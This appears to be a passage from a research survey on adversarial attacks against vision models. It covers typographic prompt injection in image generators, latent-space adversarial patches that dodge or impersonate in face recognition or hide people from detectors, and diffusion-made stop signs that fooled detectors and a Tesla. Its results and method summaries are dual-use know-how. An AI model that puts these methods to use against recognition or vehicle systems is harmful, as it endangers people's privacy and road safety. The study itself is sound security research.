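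*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) used FID instead. It covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX with IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a generator use a picture as part of its prompt. The effect depended on the written word. With FLUX, the FID was 105.5 for one target word and 146.5 for another. FID avoids the problem of CLIP reading the letters, but it doesn't measure whether the pictures came to resemble what the word means.

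*Dyslexify* (2025) describes a defence that works inside the encoder. It finds the parts of CLIP most responsible for its sensitivity to written words and suppresses them, without retraining the model. A generator that uses CLIP's image encoder might also benefit, but it would lose information when the user wants it to read text in the image.

### Searching a generator's latent space

Generators can also produce adversarial patterns. An ordinary attack adjusts each pixel of a pattern directly. A latent-space attack adjusts the generator's input z, lets the generator G turn it into a picture, and uses that picture as the pattern:

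minimise over z: L( x with G(z) pasted on )

L is the same attack loss as before, and its gradient runs back through the recogniser and then the generator. The pattern tends to look natural because a generator trained on dogs mostly produces pictures that look like dogs, whereas most combinations of pixels look like noise.

This restriction makes it harder to find a strong pattern for the surrogate model, but it may help the pattern transfer to other models because the search is less able to exploit features specific to the surrogate.

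In an early example from 2019, Sharif and colleagues trained a generative network on real eyeglass designs, then trained it further to produce frames that looked real and fooled the face recogniser. These frames impersonated people more than twice as often as the frames the team had made earlier by optimising pixels directly, so looking natural didn't make them less effective. But the comparison doesn't show how well the generated frames would transfer to an unknown system.

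### Face patches that transfer better

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) first optimised the pixels of an eyeglass-shaped patch on one face recogniser and tested it on others. Allowing larger changes to pixel values improved transfer at first, but the patch transferred less well once the limit exceeded about 40 on the 255-step scale. Impersonation also transferred better when the search began from the target's face instead of the attacker's. Both results suggested that the patches were overfitting the recogniser used to optimise them.

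They then searched the latent space of StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs of faces, and cropped each generated face to the eyeglass shape. The patch looked like pieces of a face, and the researchers expected different recognisers to respond similarly to those pieces.

The table gives success rates for patches computed on ArcFace and pasted onto digital photographs. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial systems. "Pixels" is the best version of the ordinary attack for each goal, with changes limited to 40 steps. "Pasted" means copying the target's face into the eyeglass area.

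| System attacked | Dodging: pixels | Dodging: latent space | Impersonation: pasted | Impersonation: pixels | Impersonation: latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 29.8% | 61.0% | 37.0% | 49.8% | 58.3% |
| FaceNet | 70.5% | 93.8% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 46.3% |
| Face++ | 16.3% | 79.8% | 24.3% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Aliyun | 73.5% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 17.0% |

The latent-space patches transferred better in every case. The improvement was largest for dodging, and the biggest change was on Face++. For impersonation, pasting in part of the target's face sometimes worked almost as well as optimising the pixels. But the latent-space patches did better than pasting, so they weren't just copies of the target's features.

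The advantage didn't hold in every case. When Xiao and colleagues computed impersonation patches on FaceNet, the pixel version transferred better to CosFace and ArcFace on the same photographs.

They also tried a version of StyleGAN2 trained on cars. Its patches let the attacker impersonate the target 98.5 percent of the time on ArcFace, but only 9.5 percent on CosFace and 10.8 percent on FaceNet. To transfer to other models, patches therefore have to contain features that matter for the task as well as look natural.

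In a small physical test, one volunteer wore printed frames for three targets, and the researchers used two recognisers to measure his similarity to each target. The latent-space frames gave a higher similarity than the pixel frames in five of the six comparisons. The highest similarity was about 0.33, and the researchers didn't report how many video frames would have counted as a match.

### Natural-looking patches for detectors

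Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used a similar search to hide people. They mostly used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, and set it to produce dogs. They limited how far each value in the latent input could move from zero, because extreme values produce unrealistic pictures.

The table compares one of their patches with the patch that Thys and colleagues optimised pixel by pixel, both computed on YOLOv2. Average precision is 100 percent without a patch, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

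| Detector | Plain grey patch | Thys and colleagues' patch | Natural-looking patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 2.1% | 12.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 22.5% | 43.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 12.9% | 50.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 39.4% | 52.5% |

The natural-looking patch was weaker on every detector, including those the researchers hadn't used when computing it. This is the opposite of what happened with faces. The car patches suggest this is because a face generator produces features that face recognisers use, while a picture of a dog has no obvious connection with how a detector finds people. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

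In a survey of 24 people, 66.7 and 75.0 percent called two of the dog patches natural, compared with 8.3 percent for Thys and colleagues' patch. In a second survey, every participant called a real photograph of a dog natural, and 62.5 percent said the same of another generated patch.

Relaxing the limit on the latent input made the patches stronger but less natural. Hu and colleagues suggest this trade-off is unavoidable because detectors have already learned to ignore most naturally occurring patterns. Expectation over transformations also helped less than usual. Simulating rotation improved the patches, but simulating movement made them slightly worse, perhaps because the generator couldn't produce a pattern that worked under so many conditions.

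In a physical test, one person wore a shirt with a patch computed on the detector YOLOv4-tiny and stood about 2 metres from the camera. The detector found the wearer in 24 to 38 percent of cases indoors and 43 to 44 percent outdoors. It always found a second person in an ordinary shirt.

### Diffusion-made adversarial images

Later researchers replaced these networks with diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 18 papers that use diffusion models in attacks on image classifiers. One common method runs the generation process backwards to find a latent representation of a photograph, changes that representation slightly, and denoises the result. Another uses the classifier's gradient at each denoising step to push the image towards the wrong label.

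*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen et al., 2024) gives two reasons for using diffusion models to make adversarial images. First, repeated denoising removes much of the fine noise that makes an adversarial image look suspicious. Second, diffusion models trained to generate pictures also learn to distinguish objects, so an attacker can use one as an extra surrogate. A change that also confuses the diffusion model may depend less on the peculiarities of one classifier.

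A per-pixel limit such as 8/255 doesn't suit these attacks, because moving an edge or changing a texture can change pixel values by much more than that while the picture still looks natural. This also makes their success rates hard to compare with those of ordinary attacks. Larger changes may also alter what the picture shows, in which case a new label could be correct.

### Stop signs that people don't recognise

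Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, fooled object detectors without using gradients. They wrote prompts such as "blue stop sign", "square stop sign" and "stop sign with 'hello' on it", each meant to remove or alter a feature that people use to recognize the sign. They generated 50 pictures for each combination of changes and tested them on five detectors.

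They also showed pictures from DeepFloyd IF to 82 people and asked whether each contained a stop sign. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detectors found a stop sign, averaged over the five, and the share of people's answers that were "yes":

| Feature removed or altered | DALL-E 2, detectors | Stable Diffusion 2, detectors | DeepFloyd IF, detectors | DeepFloyd IF, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
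| None | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

Changing the word on DeepFloyd's signs lowered the detectors' rate by only 10 percentage points, but lowered people's rate from 56 to 7 percent. Sato and colleagues conclude that such pictures are effective against detectors and stealthy to people.

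But the two rates come from different sets of pictures. The detectors processed all 50, while people saw three for each prompt, chosen from those that had fooled at least one detector. People also said "yes" to only 65 percent of real photographs of stop signs, so some participants were probably inattentive or used a strict definition. The gap between people and detectors is still large, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

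The researchers attribute this to fragile features that diffusion models add and people can't see. To test this explanation, they trained one classifier on ordinary pictures and another on pictures filtered to keep mainly robust features, following the method of Ilyas and colleagues. When the prompts removed all four visible features, the share of pictures labelled as stop signs fell from 93 to 78 percent for the ordinary classifier and from 93 to 61 percent for the one trained on filtered pictures.

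The difference suggests that fragile features contribute. But the filtered classifier still labelled most of the pictures as stop signs, including 92 percent of DeepFloyd's. Much of what it recognised was therefore probably visible, such as a white border, a pole or a roadside setting, none of which the prompts removed. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering method wasn't designed for generated pictures and that they haven't fully established the cause.

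The detectors' training may also explain part of the gap. All five were trained on COCO, a set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object, and its only label for a road sign is "stop sign". Learning to tell a stop sign from a red octagon that reads "hello" would therefore have done little to improve their accuracy in training. People know many kinds of sign and can read the word.

The pictures also fooled a commercial system. The researchers printed 11 of them on ordinary paper and showed them to the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, which displayed a stop sign for 8 (73 percent). They had chosen these 11 for their high scores on detectors, so that rate does not apply to a typical picture. The effect varied with distance, and the researchers doubted that it posed an immediate threat to fast-moving cars.

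Whether this is an attack depends partly on how someone chooses the pictures. Writing "blue stop sign" in a prompt doesn't optimise anything against a detector, and the results mostly show that detectors and people rely on different features. Choosing the pictures with the highest detector scores and showing them to a car is a simple black-box attack, much like testing altered speed signs on a television before printing them.

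Whether a label is an error also depends on what the system is for. A car's designers would consider it an error if the car displayed a stop sign for a blue square that no driver would obey, but "stop sign" might be a reasonable label for the same picture in software that sorts pictures by subject.
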